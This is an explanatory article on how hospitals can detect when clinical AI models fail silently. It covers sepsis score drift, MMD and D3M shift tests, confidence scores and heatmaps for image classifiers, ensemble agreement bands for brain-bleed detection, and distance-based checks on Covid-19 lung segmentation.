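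The new version also seems to depend much less on what doctors have already done. When the team used only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The team acknowledges that the alerts themselves could still have inflated the labels. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been prompting doctors in the same way.

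The threshold that found 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected. The model also doesn't give reliable scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without that result, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases found there from 60% to about 42%. Many of them had probably just arrived in the emergency department, where doctors would be examining them anyway.

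The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. A typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores, and in the main analysis a stay counted as a success if any score before onset crossed the threshold. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within 12 hours, they found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. The AUROC for individual scores was lower, at 0.75 to 0.85. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers evaluate such models by patient, which doesn't show this difference.

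### Comparing recent patients with earlier ones

Since diagnoses arrive late and treatment distorts them, a hospital may want a warning that doesn't need them. The usual approach is a two-sample test. A program compares a reference window of past inputs with a window of recent ones and estimates how often a difference as large as the one it finds would arise by chance if nothing had changed.

A larger window can detect smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill. Suppose that 10% of patients in the reference window had a fever and 15% of recent ones do. With 100 patients in each window, the difference is about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, it is more than three standard errors, and the program would raise an alarm. But a hospital that admits 50 patients a day needs 20 days to collect 1,000 patients, compared with two days for 100.

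Real inputs have hundreds of variables, and a shift may affect only the way they occur together. One test that can detect this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones. If x and x′ are records from the reference window, and y and y′ are recent ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

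If nothing has changed, records in one window resemble those in the other as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether the result is too large, the program splits all the records at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps a thousand times. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than, say, 95% of the values from the random splits.

That choice sets the false-alarm rate at 5% per test. A hospital that tested one model every week would get two or three false alarms a year, and with 20 models it would get about one a week. Setting the rate at 0.1% would cut this to about one a year across all 20, but the test would need a larger shift or a larger window to raise an alarm.

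### Covid-19 in the chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They monitored a classifier that looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One network condensed each image into 512 numbers, and the classifier's output supplied another 14. The researchers applied the MMD test to each set of numbers and to both together. To look for a shift during the pandemic, they drew 500 images from each of two 30-day windows, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved the windows forward in time.

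The combined test detected the arrival of Covid-19, and later the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

The AUROC didn't necessarily hide a failure, because Covid-19 was not one of the 14 findings and a classifier can correctly report an opacity in the lung without knowing which disease caused it. But the average could have hidden a drop in a single finding, since a fall from 0.85 to 0.71 in one would lower an average over 14 by just 0.01. In other experiments by Kore and colleagues, measures for individual findings did change more than the averages. The true answers in all of these comparisons came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and a shift in the patients can affect such a program too.

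The researchers also created artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to the recent window. With 4,000 images in each window, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase in those over 65. They could not explain the difference. When they added men, the test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but detected no increase with 500. Since 500 images had been enough to detect the shift caused by Covid-19, the pandemic must have changed the X-rays much more than a different mix of men and women would. A small hospital could need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

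A drift alarm can be useful even to a hospital that already checks its model by hand. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and 90% of the patients are men. Each month the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women and finds an accuracy of about 91%. If the patients change to 90% women, the real accuracy drops to about 81%, but the hospital will still measure about 91% if it keeps checking 90 men and 10 women.

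### Shifts that do no harm

A two-sample test will also raise an alarm for harmless changes. If a hospital opens a clinic for young athletes, its chest X-rays will look different, but the classifier may well do better on them than before. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* separates these three properties of a shift for this reason. Kore and colleagues accept such alarms and treat each one as a reason to collect new labels and measure the accuracy again. This requires fewer labels than continuous labelling, but if most alarms turn out to be harmless, staff will probably stop following them up.

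Another answer is to allow for the harmless changes in advance. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated this with stored chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts. For each finding, their program used the patient's age and sex to predict how likely the AI was to report it, and a cumulative-sum chart added up the departures from that prediction. A rise in the number of elderly patients, who tend to have more findings, would therefore not raise an alarm by itself. The team designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, and ran 5,000 simulations per finding to set alarm limits with a false-alarm probability of about 5%. The outputs stayed mostly stable. The results cover only one trust, because the system kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the other trust's data expired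 before the researchers extracted them.

Adjusting for age and sex can't remove other kinds of harmless change. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead try to measure whether a shift has made the model's predictions less dependable. Their method, D3M, uses the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. These models agree on patients similar to those in the training data and tend to disagree on patients the data covered poorly.

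D3M trains the last layer of a neural network so that it represents a whole range of plausible versions. The program then draws a batch of m patients from data like the training set, samples K versions, and calculates for each:

disagreement rate = number of patients for whom this version and the main model differ / m

It keeps the highest of the K rates and repeats this with many batches to measure how high the figure gets when nothing has changed. In use, it calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if that figure exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the earlier figures. This step needs neither labels nor the original training data.

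If the model predicts death within 14 days and the hospital begins to admit many young people with minor infections, a two-sample test would raise an alarm. D3M probably wouldn't, because every version would predict that these patients will survive. If the new patients had a combination of illnesses that was rare in the training data, the versions' predictions would differ more often and D3M would raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including one from hospital patients in internal medicine. They report few false alarms for harmless shifts and detection rates for harmful shifts that were competitive with those of existing methods.

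The mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and the fever problem in Michigan shows why that matters. If all the versions had been trained on data from patients before the pandemic, they could all have wrongly agreed that a fever with fast breathing pointed to bacterial sepsis. D3M would then have raised an alarm only if the Covid-19 patients also differed in ways that made the versions disagree.

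A hospital that buys its score may be unable to use D3M. The method needs a neural network whose last layer the developer has trained in this particular way, and the current Epic model is proprietary and made of decision trees. The hospital can still run two-sample tests on the inputs and scores it stores. If a test detects a change, clinicians will have to review a sample of patients, including some without alerts, to find out whether the score has become less accurate.

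## Image classifiers: finding the confident errors

Tests such as MMD and D3M compare whole batches of patients, so a radiologist can't use them to find which of today's scans the software has misread. That requires a confidence score for each image, so that the hospital can send those with low scores to a person. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use the term "silent failure" only when both the classifier and the confidence score fail on an image, so that a wrong answer comes with high confidence.

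### From raw scores to a confidence score

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes. Its last layer gives each class a raw score z, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Suppose a program sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and normal, and one image gets logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program reports pneumonia, and the largest probability, 0.84, can serve as the confidence score, which researchers call the maximum softmax response. This score needs no extra computation because the program has already calculated it.

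Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits of −6, −8 and −9 would get the same three probabilities, although every logit is far lower. The program also has no "none of these" option, so even an X-ray of a knee would get three probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them might be high. Training makes overconfidence more likely because it keeps pushing the probability of the right class towards 1 even after the network classifies the image correctly.

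Calibrating a classifier so that its probabilities match how often it is right isn't enough to identify its wrong answers. Suppose a classifier gives 90% to its answer on every image and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat calibration and the prevention of silent failures as separate tasks.

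Another common score is entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. With two classes, entropy and the maximum softmax response rank images in the same order, since both depend only on how far the probabilities are from 50%.

### Repeated runs and learned scores

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once the network is in use. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, each time with different units switched off.

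Suppose the normal network gives a brain scan a 90% probability of a bleed, and three dropout runs give 95%, 90% and 55%. Averaging the runs lowers the confidence score from 0.90 to 0.80, because the answer depends partly on which units were active. The runs can also show the kind of uncertainty. If half of them gave 99% and the other half 1%, the average would be 50%, which has the highest possible entropy, but the average entropy of the individual runs would be low. If every run gave 50%, both would be high.

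Other methods train the network to produce a separate confidence score. ConfidNet adds an extension that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If a scan shows a bleed and the classifier gives 0.1 to "bleed" and 0.9 to "no bleed", the softmax confidence is 0.9, but the extension is trained to output 0.1. The extension learns from the training images, and a classifier that fits those images very well makes few errors on them for the extension to learn from.

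Deep Gamblers adds an output to the network, called a reservation, to which it can assign some of the probability that would otherwise all go to the classes. In DeVries and Taylor's method, a low confidence score during training moves the network's answer towards the correct one but also adds a penalty, so the network does best by giving low scores only to images it would otherwise get wrong.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

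To compare such scores, researchers rank the test images from most to least confident and draw a risk-coverage curve, in which the risk is the error rate among the images kept. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all possible cut-offs:

AURC = (1/n) × the sum, for k = 1 to n, of (errors among the k most confident images) / k

Suppose a classifier gets two of five images wrong, and the images are ranked from highest to lowest confidence. With one confidence score, the errors rank first and fourth, so the classification with the highest confidence is wrong. A better score ranks the errors fourth and fifth.

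| Images kept | Risk with errors at ranks 1 and 4 | Risk with errors at ranks 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0/3 = 0.00 |
| 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.547 | 0.130 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the area is about four times larger when its most confident prediction is wrong. The error at rank 1 contributes 0.457 to the total area because that image is kept at every cut-off, while the error at rank 4 contributes 0.09.

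If the confidence score ranked images at random, the AURC would on average equal the classifier's error rate, here 0.4. The AURC can therefore fall either because the score gets better at ranking errors last or because the classifier makes fewer errors. Bungert and colleagues want a measure that combines the two, since the remaining errors affect a hospital regardless of how the others were prevented. But a hospital will use only one cut-off, and the AURC gives equal weight to all cut-offs, including those that would leave nearly every image to the radiologists.

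### The German Cancer Research Center benchmark

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. None of the more advanced methods consistently beat the softmax baseline. But the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the comparison didn't cover images from new sources, a major cause of failures in practice.

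Bungert and colleagues, at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, added distribution shifts to four tasks, which used chest X-rays, close-up photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells, and CT scans of lung nodules. Corruption shifts changed the brightness of the images, blurred or distorted them, or added noise. In an acquisition shift, the test images came from a hospital or laboratory batch that had supplied no training images. In a manifestation shift, the test images showed a variant of the disease that was missing from the training data, such as nodules with spiky edges.

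The team compared nine scores. The table gives the AURC (in percent, lower is better) for five of them on two of the tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Score | X-rays: no shift | X-rays: corrupted | X-rays: other hospitals | Skin: no shift | Skin: corrupted | Skin: other hospitals | Skin: new lesion types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
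| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 51.1 |
| Deep Gamblers training, with dropout runs | 14.4 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 50.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 45.5 |

With plain softmax, the AURC for chest X-rays was about 50% larger when the images came from other hospitals. For skin lesions, it was very small on the original lesion types but rose about ninetyfold, to near 50%, when the classifier was tested on new ones. The new types were benign lesions that look like keratoses (rough, scaly growths) and actinic keratoses, which the benchmark counted as malignant. A classifier would have an AURC near 50% if it chose between benign and malignant at random and its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. A doctor who tried this system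 on the original lesion types would have had good reason to trust it and no warning of how badly it would do on the new ones.

Deep Gamblers training with dropout runs had the best result on familiar X-rays but did worse than plain softmax on X-rays from other hospitals. The same happened with the microscope images. Without a shift, its area was 7.5%, against 13.3% for softmax, but on new laboratory batches it was 33.2%, against 32.4%. A hospital that picked a score based on the vendor's internal tests could easily pick the wrong one.

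Averages over several hospitals can hide even larger differences. For skin images, DeVries and Taylor's method performed best on test images from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York but poorly on those from the Hospital Clinic in Barcelona. For chest X-rays, dropout runs helped when the images were too bright but hurt when they were too dark.

Averaging softmax over dropout runs gave the best results overall, but the improvement was small, and on the skin images it changed none of the figures. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can reliably prevent silent failures, and that three of the four tasks had substantial rates of them. The chest X-ray figures may look somewhat worse than they should, because programs extracted many of the labels from radiologists' reports, and a correct reading counts as an error when its label is wrong.

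The team also built a tool called SF-Visuals to look at the most confident errors. It plots images close together when the classifier represents them similarly. Some malignant skin lesions from New York were deep among the benign ones in this plot. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, so the classifier treated them as ordinary benign lesions. Brightening a photograph could have the same effect, because it made a malignant lesion look smoother. Confidence scores are normally low near the boundary between the classes, but these errors are far from it.

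### A larger evaluation in 2026

Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues followed this up in *Failure detection in biomedical image classification under realistic distribution shifts* (2026). Their published software, *FailCatcher*, runs the comparison on eight internal test sets and three external ones, which include abdominal CT scans, tissue slides and skin images from other centres.

FailCatcher keeps softmax and dropout from the Heidelberg benchmark but none of its learned scores. It adds the largest logit before softmax, which could distinguish the two X-rays with identical probabilities in the earlier example. It also compares the answers of five networks trained on different parts of the data, and measures how much the answer changes when a program alters the image slightly and how far the image is from the training images.

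The conclusion seems to have changed much less. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites both this evaluation and Bernhardt and colleagues' as evidence that no confidence score consistently beats simple baselines across tasks and shifts.

### Heatmaps as error detectors

Many image classifiers show a heatmap, or saliency map, that colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer. Ideally, a radiologist would distrust a report of pneumonia if the bright area were over the patient's shoulder. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a computer could use heatmaps to detect individual errors.

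The researchers trained two kinds of network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): a convolutional network, which builds up patterns from small neighbouring areas, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model judged up to 12 findings separately on each X-ray, making 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

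For each heatmap, the team measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. Evenly spread heat gives 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image adjusts for some hospitals framing the chest more tightly than others.

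The team's confidence score was the distance between the model's output and the threshold for reporting the finding, which they call the margin. They also checked how much the probability changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They evaluated each signal by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

For findings reported by the convolutional network, enrichment was no better than chance at the NIH (AUROC 0.48) and Stanford (0.49), and reached 0.62 in Hanoi. The margin did better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Typical enrichment values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong findings, because the heat was on the chest in both cases.

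The main test was whether heatmaps could improve error detection beyond what confidence alone achieved. Chapagai and colleagues fitted one error detector to half of the NIH test patients using the margin and the mirror check, and another that also used enrichment. They tested both detectors on the remaining NIH patients and at the other sites. The confidence intervals ruled out a gain in AUROC of more than 0.011 from enrichment for either model at any site. For positive findings, the largest observed gain was 0.005.

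For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment from the heatmaps reduced the detector's AUROC by 0.023. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjustment for the margin and the mirror check, so the detector learned to treat concentrated heat as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated heat was a sign that a finding was correct, so applying the NIH rule there worsened the detector's performance.

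Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings, since enrichment was nearly useless within most findings at both sites. The labels also differed, as five radiologists agreed on those in Hanoi, while the NIH labels came from reports and contained more mistakes. Refitting the detector with Hanoi's own labels gave concentrated heat the right sign but still didn't clearly improve the detection of false positives.

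The mathematics of the convolutional network helps to explain why its heatmaps added so little. In this type of network, the heatmap before negative values are removed satisfies

sum of the heat over the whole image = number of locations × (class logit − a constant)

The heatmap therefore spreads the class score over the image. A confident false positive has a high score, and its heat is usually in the chest, just as it is for a true positive. In these tests, the location of the heat rarely gave the team information that the score didn't.

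Refitting the detector with local labels raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.03 for the convolutional network at Stanford and by 0.05 for the transformer. Even so, Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use its labelled cases to reset the thresholds. When the team kept the NIH threshold at Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8%, or about one of the 121 cases. The network still ranked these X-rays fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.82.

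Confidence was modestly more useful than the heatmaps. When the team kept the half of the convolutional network's Hanoi findings with the largest margins, the share of false positives fell from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heat reduced it only to 50%. No radiologists read the heatmaps in the study, so it doesn't show how they would use them. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' diagnoses.

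### Asking several models

A hospital can also compare a model with others. To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks for the same task from different random starting points. These networks tend to disagree on hard cases, as the versions of a model in D3M do, so the spread of their answers on one image can serve as a confidence score.

*SpatialUQ* (2026) compares 16 scores for detecting failures on 25,596 NIH chest X-rays. A five-network ensemble had an AUROC of 0.81, while low softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than chance. Rescaling the confidence to improve its calibration left its AUROC at 0.40.

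That appears to contradict the heatmap study, in which confidence was the best signal on X-rays from the same hospital, but *SpatialUQ* defines failure differently. It counts the quarter of images with the highest Brier scores as failures, whether or not the final label was wrong. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. The results suggest that an ensemble detects poor probabilities well, but a hospital would have to test separately whether it also catches wrong labels.

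Ensembles have also done well when the task is to outline an organ or tumour. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that low overlap between the outlines drawn by different networks was a simple and strong sign of failure. In the same benchmark, networks drew poor outlines on some Covid-19 and kidney tumour scans from the same source as the training scans, and good outlines on some scans from elsewhere.

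The way a program combines the votes matters too. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) describes a confidence score for microscope slides of tissue that several large pretrained models classify. The score is

1 − H(q) / log C

where C is the number of classes, q is a set of pooled probabilities and H is its entropy. If all the models agree, q comes from the most confident one. If only some agree, q is the average of the two models that are most confident in the majority answer. If no two agree, q is the average of all the models.

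Suppose five models classify a slide as cancer or benign. If all five say cancer and the most confident gives it 95%, the score is 0.71. Suppose instead that three say cancer, with probabilities of 95%, 93% and 60%, while the other two are 99% sure the slide is benign. The program averages only the 95% and the 93%, so the score drops only to 0.67. If it averaged all five models, the probability of cancer would be 50% and the score would be zero. This example is extreme, but it shows that a hospital should check how much a confident minority can lower the score before relying on it to find disagreements.

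### Agreement bands for brain bleeds

Researchers at Stanford University have applied the idea to software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Five independent submodels analyze the same scan as the detector, and their level of agreement with it determines the result's band, which has a recommended action. Such a monitor needs only the detector's final answer, so a hospital can use one with a commercial product whose internal workings are secret.

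For example, a hospital might use three bands. If four or five submodels agree with the detector, the radiologist reads the scan as usual. If two or three agree, the radiologist looks at the scan again before signing the report. If one or none agrees, a second radiologist reads the scan without seeing the detector's answer.

Bands are more practical than a rule that flags every disagreement. If each submodel is wrong on 10% of scans, independently of the others, at least one of the five will contradict a correct detector on 41% of scans. Three or more will contradict it on fewer than 1%.

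The number of useful flags also depends on how common bleeds are. Suppose the detector finds 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of the other scans, and the monitor flags 60% of its errors and 4% of its correct answers. These figures are invented. For 10,000 scans, they give:

| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" results flagged | Of these, wrong | "No bleed" results flagged | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
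| 30% | 318 | 210 (66%) | 446 | 180 (40%) |
| 5% | 303 | 285 (94%) | 391 | 30 (8%) |
| 1% | 301 | 297 (99%) | 382 | 6 (2%) |

When bleeds are rare, most "bleed" results are false alarms, so a flag on one is usually right. Nearly all "no bleed" results are correct, so most flags on them waste time. A monitor that works well in a trauma centre could therefore frustrate radiologists at an outpatient clinic, where bleeds are rarer, even though its catch rate is the same at both. The clinic might still keep the flags on "no bleed" results, because a missed bleed can be fatal and a second look takes only a few minutes.

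### When the models are wrong together

An ensemble can catch an error only if some of its members get the image right. Networks with different designs can still make the same mistake if they share training images, labelling errors or a pretrained starting network. A type of bleed that is rare in one public collection will be rare for every developer who uses that collection. Motion during the scan can also blur the image and hide a small bleed from all the models.

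Suppose the detector and the five submodels are each wrong on 10% of scans. In one hospital, their errors are independent. In another, 2% of scans show a kind of bleed that each of the six models gets wrong 90% of the time. They make fewer errors on the other scans, so each is still wrong on 10% overall. The table shows what happens to the detector's answers on 10,000 scans.

| Submodels that agree with the detector | Independent errors: right | Independent errors: wrong | Shared blind spot: right | Shared blind spot: wrong |
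|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 8,267 | fewer than 1 | 8,450 | 166 |
| 2 or 3 | 729 | 81 | 530 | 63 |
| 0 or 1 | 4 | 919 | 20 | 772 |

The top band is almost free of mistakes when errors are independent, but with the shared blind spot it contains 166 wrong answers, most of them missed bleeds of the same kind. The problem would not show up in the ordinary figures, because every model is as accurate as before. The top band is also slightly larger, so the monitor appears to be working a little better.

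Radiologists can uncover the problem by reviewing unflagged scans, provided they don't see the models' answers. A random sample of 300 scans from the top band would contain about six errors, but if the submodels' errors were independent, it would almost certainly contain none. If the errors they find resemble one another, the developers can add a submodel trained on other hospitals' scans or on more examples of that kind of bleed. Another submodel trained on the same collection would probably give the same wrong answers.

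## Lung scans from another hospital: measuring distance from the training data

Segmentation software outlines structures in a medical scan instead of classifying the whole image. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers trained programs to outline damaged lung tissue on CT scans so that doctors could measure how far the disease had spread. In *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2021), González, Gotkowski and colleagues showed that such a program can draw bad outlines on scans from new sources without any sign that they are wrong. They proposed a detector that measures how far a scan is from the training scans.

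The team built the program with nnU-Net, a framework that automatically adapts a segmentation network to the data. Nine of the ten best entries in a Covid-19 segmentation competition had used it. The team trained the program on 160 of the competition's 199 scans, which came from several centres and countries. They tested it on other scans from the competition, 50 from a public collection called Mosmed, 20 from another called Radiopedia, and 50 from an in-house collection.

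They measured the quality of each outline with the Dice score, which compares the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the program marked, A, with the set that experts marked, B:

Dice = 2 × (number of voxels in both A and B) / (number in A + number in B)

Scores range from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The team considered any outline scoring below 0.6 a misleading picture of the infection. Scores were considerably lower on all three outside collections. On one Mosmed scan, the program drew a real lesion too large and marked two healthy areas near the top of the lungs as infected. Even a trained radiologist might not spot these errors at once, because Covid-19 can cause several separate patches, including in the upper lungs.

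Some of the drop may come from differences in how experts labelled the scans. The experts who labelled the competition scans drew broad outlines around the lesions, and the program learned to do the same. It therefore scores lower on a collection with tighter outlines, even when it finds every lesion.

### From internal features to a distance

A segmentation network condenses a scan into internal features, numbers that describe patterns in the image, and then builds the outline from them. The detector uses these features as follows:

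1. It cuts each training scan into overlapping blocks, runs them through the trained network and records the features at the middle of the network. It averages neighbouring values until each block has fewer than 10,000 numbers.
2. It calculates the mean of these features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. For a new scan, it records the features z of each block in the same way and calculates their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.
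4. It combines the distances of all the blocks into one average for the scan, which serves as the anomaly score.
5. It flags the scan if the score is above a threshold.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose there are only two features, a and b, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula then becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

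The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 2.8. But D² is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, for the first point and 15.2 / 0.19, or 80, for the second. The two features nearly always rise and fall together, so a high value for one is very unusual when the other is low, but normal when both are high. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 12% of training blocks have a D² at least as large as the first point's, and practically none have one as large as the second's. A program that checked each feature separately would miss the second point, because a value of 2 or −2 is not rare for either feature alone.

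The detector works without retraining the network and adds little computing time. But it needs access to the network's internal features, which a hospital may not have with a commercial product. Its performance also depends on which features it uses. In a later experiment by the same group, features from the middle of the network separated competition scans from outside ones with an AUROC of 0.96, while features from the output end did no better than chance.

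### Setting the threshold on held-out scans

In 2021, the team set the threshold so that at least 95% of held-out validation scans fell below it. They had only four such scans, so the threshold was the highest of the four scores. A new scan of the same kind has a one in five chance of exceeding it, because each of the five scans is equally likely to have the highest score. With 19 held-out scans, the chance falls to 5%. With 99, a hospital could use the fifth-highest score, which also gives 5% but depends much less on any single scan.

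The published error rates imply that the detector flagged four of the 35 competition test scans and missed six of the 120 outside scans. All six had Dice scores above 0.6, so the detector flagged every bad outline among the outside scans. The same procedure missed 22 outside scans when it used Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence score, and 70 when it used softmax confidence.

In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) tested more kinds of shift and set the threshold on the 160 training scans instead. This is risky because the network has already been fitted to those scans, so new scans of the same kind can measure as farther from the training data. The detector flagged about 13% of the competition test scans, not 5%. On a different network, HighResNet, the best version caught every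 outside scan but also flagged roughly 29 of the 39 competition test scans. A hospital that checked only the outside scans would have missed this problem.

The table shows the share of unusual scans that each score failed to flag with nnU-Net.

| Unusual scans | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax | Dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosmed and Radiopedia | 4% | 84% | 79% |
| Competition scans with added noise, blur and other artefacts | 45% | 94% | 100% |
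| Competition scans resized, rotated or moved | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| In-house, Covid-19 | 14% | 42% | 58% |
| In-house, mostly other lung diseases | 18% | 62% | 90% |
| Scans for spleen examinations | 7% | 85% | 68% |
| Scans for colon cancer | 0% | 81% | 66% |

The distance did best on every row. It was especially useful for scans of the wrong part of the body, which someone might send to the program by mistake. It was weakest on scans with artefacts. Many of the artefact scans it passed were only slightly altered, and the program still outlined them well, but it outlined some of the passed scans badly.

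### Unusual scans with good outlines and ordinary scans with bad ones

The detector flagged too many scans in almost every experiment. On one Radiopedia scan, the program found all the lesions and added only a tiny extra patch, but the detector still flagged the scan. The problem was clearer on the in-house scans, where the program did much worse on other lung diseases than on Covid-19, but the detector gave both groups similar scores. Its scores reflected that the scans came from somewhere else, but not which ones the program would get wrong.

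A hospital that installed this program could therefore see flags on most of its scans, as happened with 86% of the in-house Covid-19 cases. That would be a good reason to test the program on local scans before using it, but it would not help much in choosing which scans to review. The hospital could stop the flags by recalculating the mean and covariance from its own scans, but the outlines would be just as bad and would no longer be flagged.

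The detector also missed bad outlines on ordinary competition scans whose lesions were very small or differed from those in the training data. A small lesion changes few of the features, so the scan as a whole can be close to the training data even when the program misses the lesion. González and colleagues recommend combining the distance with a score designed to detect uncertain predictions on familiar scans, but neither dropout nor mirrored copies of the scan worked well for this in their tests.

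### Comparing several outlines

Pairwise Dice deals with both problems better because it compares outlines instead of scans. Several networks outline the same structure, and a program averages the Dice scores of all pairs of outlines. Five networks make ten pairs, so if four of them draw the same outline and the fifth has a Dice score of 0.5 with each of the others, the average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. A low average leads to a flag. Networks can agree on a clear lesion in an unusual scan and disagree on a faint one in an ordinary scan.

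*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* compared this method with the Mahalanobis distance and several others on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid-19 lungs. The Covid-19 test used the same three public collections as González and colleagues. Pairwise Dice between five networks was the best method overall at finding bad outlines, and pairwise Dice between dropout runs of one network was a close second. For Covid-19 and kidney tumours, the average Dice score of the accepted outlines was more than 0.1 higher when using five networks than when using a single network's confidence, partly because the five networks together drew better outlines.

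The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most of the datasets at detecting scans from a different source, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. Its original evaluation had mostly measured the first task. The result for Covid-19 depends somewhat on how a bad outline is defined, because the distance sometimes ranked first there when the researchers measured how far apart the boundaries were instead of how much the areas overlapped.

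In one kidney scan from the benchmark, though, all the networks marked the same tissue outside the kidneys and the same extra kidney, so pairwise Dice did not flag the scan.

Newer results mostly support comparing outlines. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a program already installed at a cancer centre in Houston, using 400 scans from the centre's own patients and 100 from other sites, almost all of them outside the centre. Three readers, two of them radiologists, judged whether each outline would need major editing. By majority vote, 18 of the 500 would.

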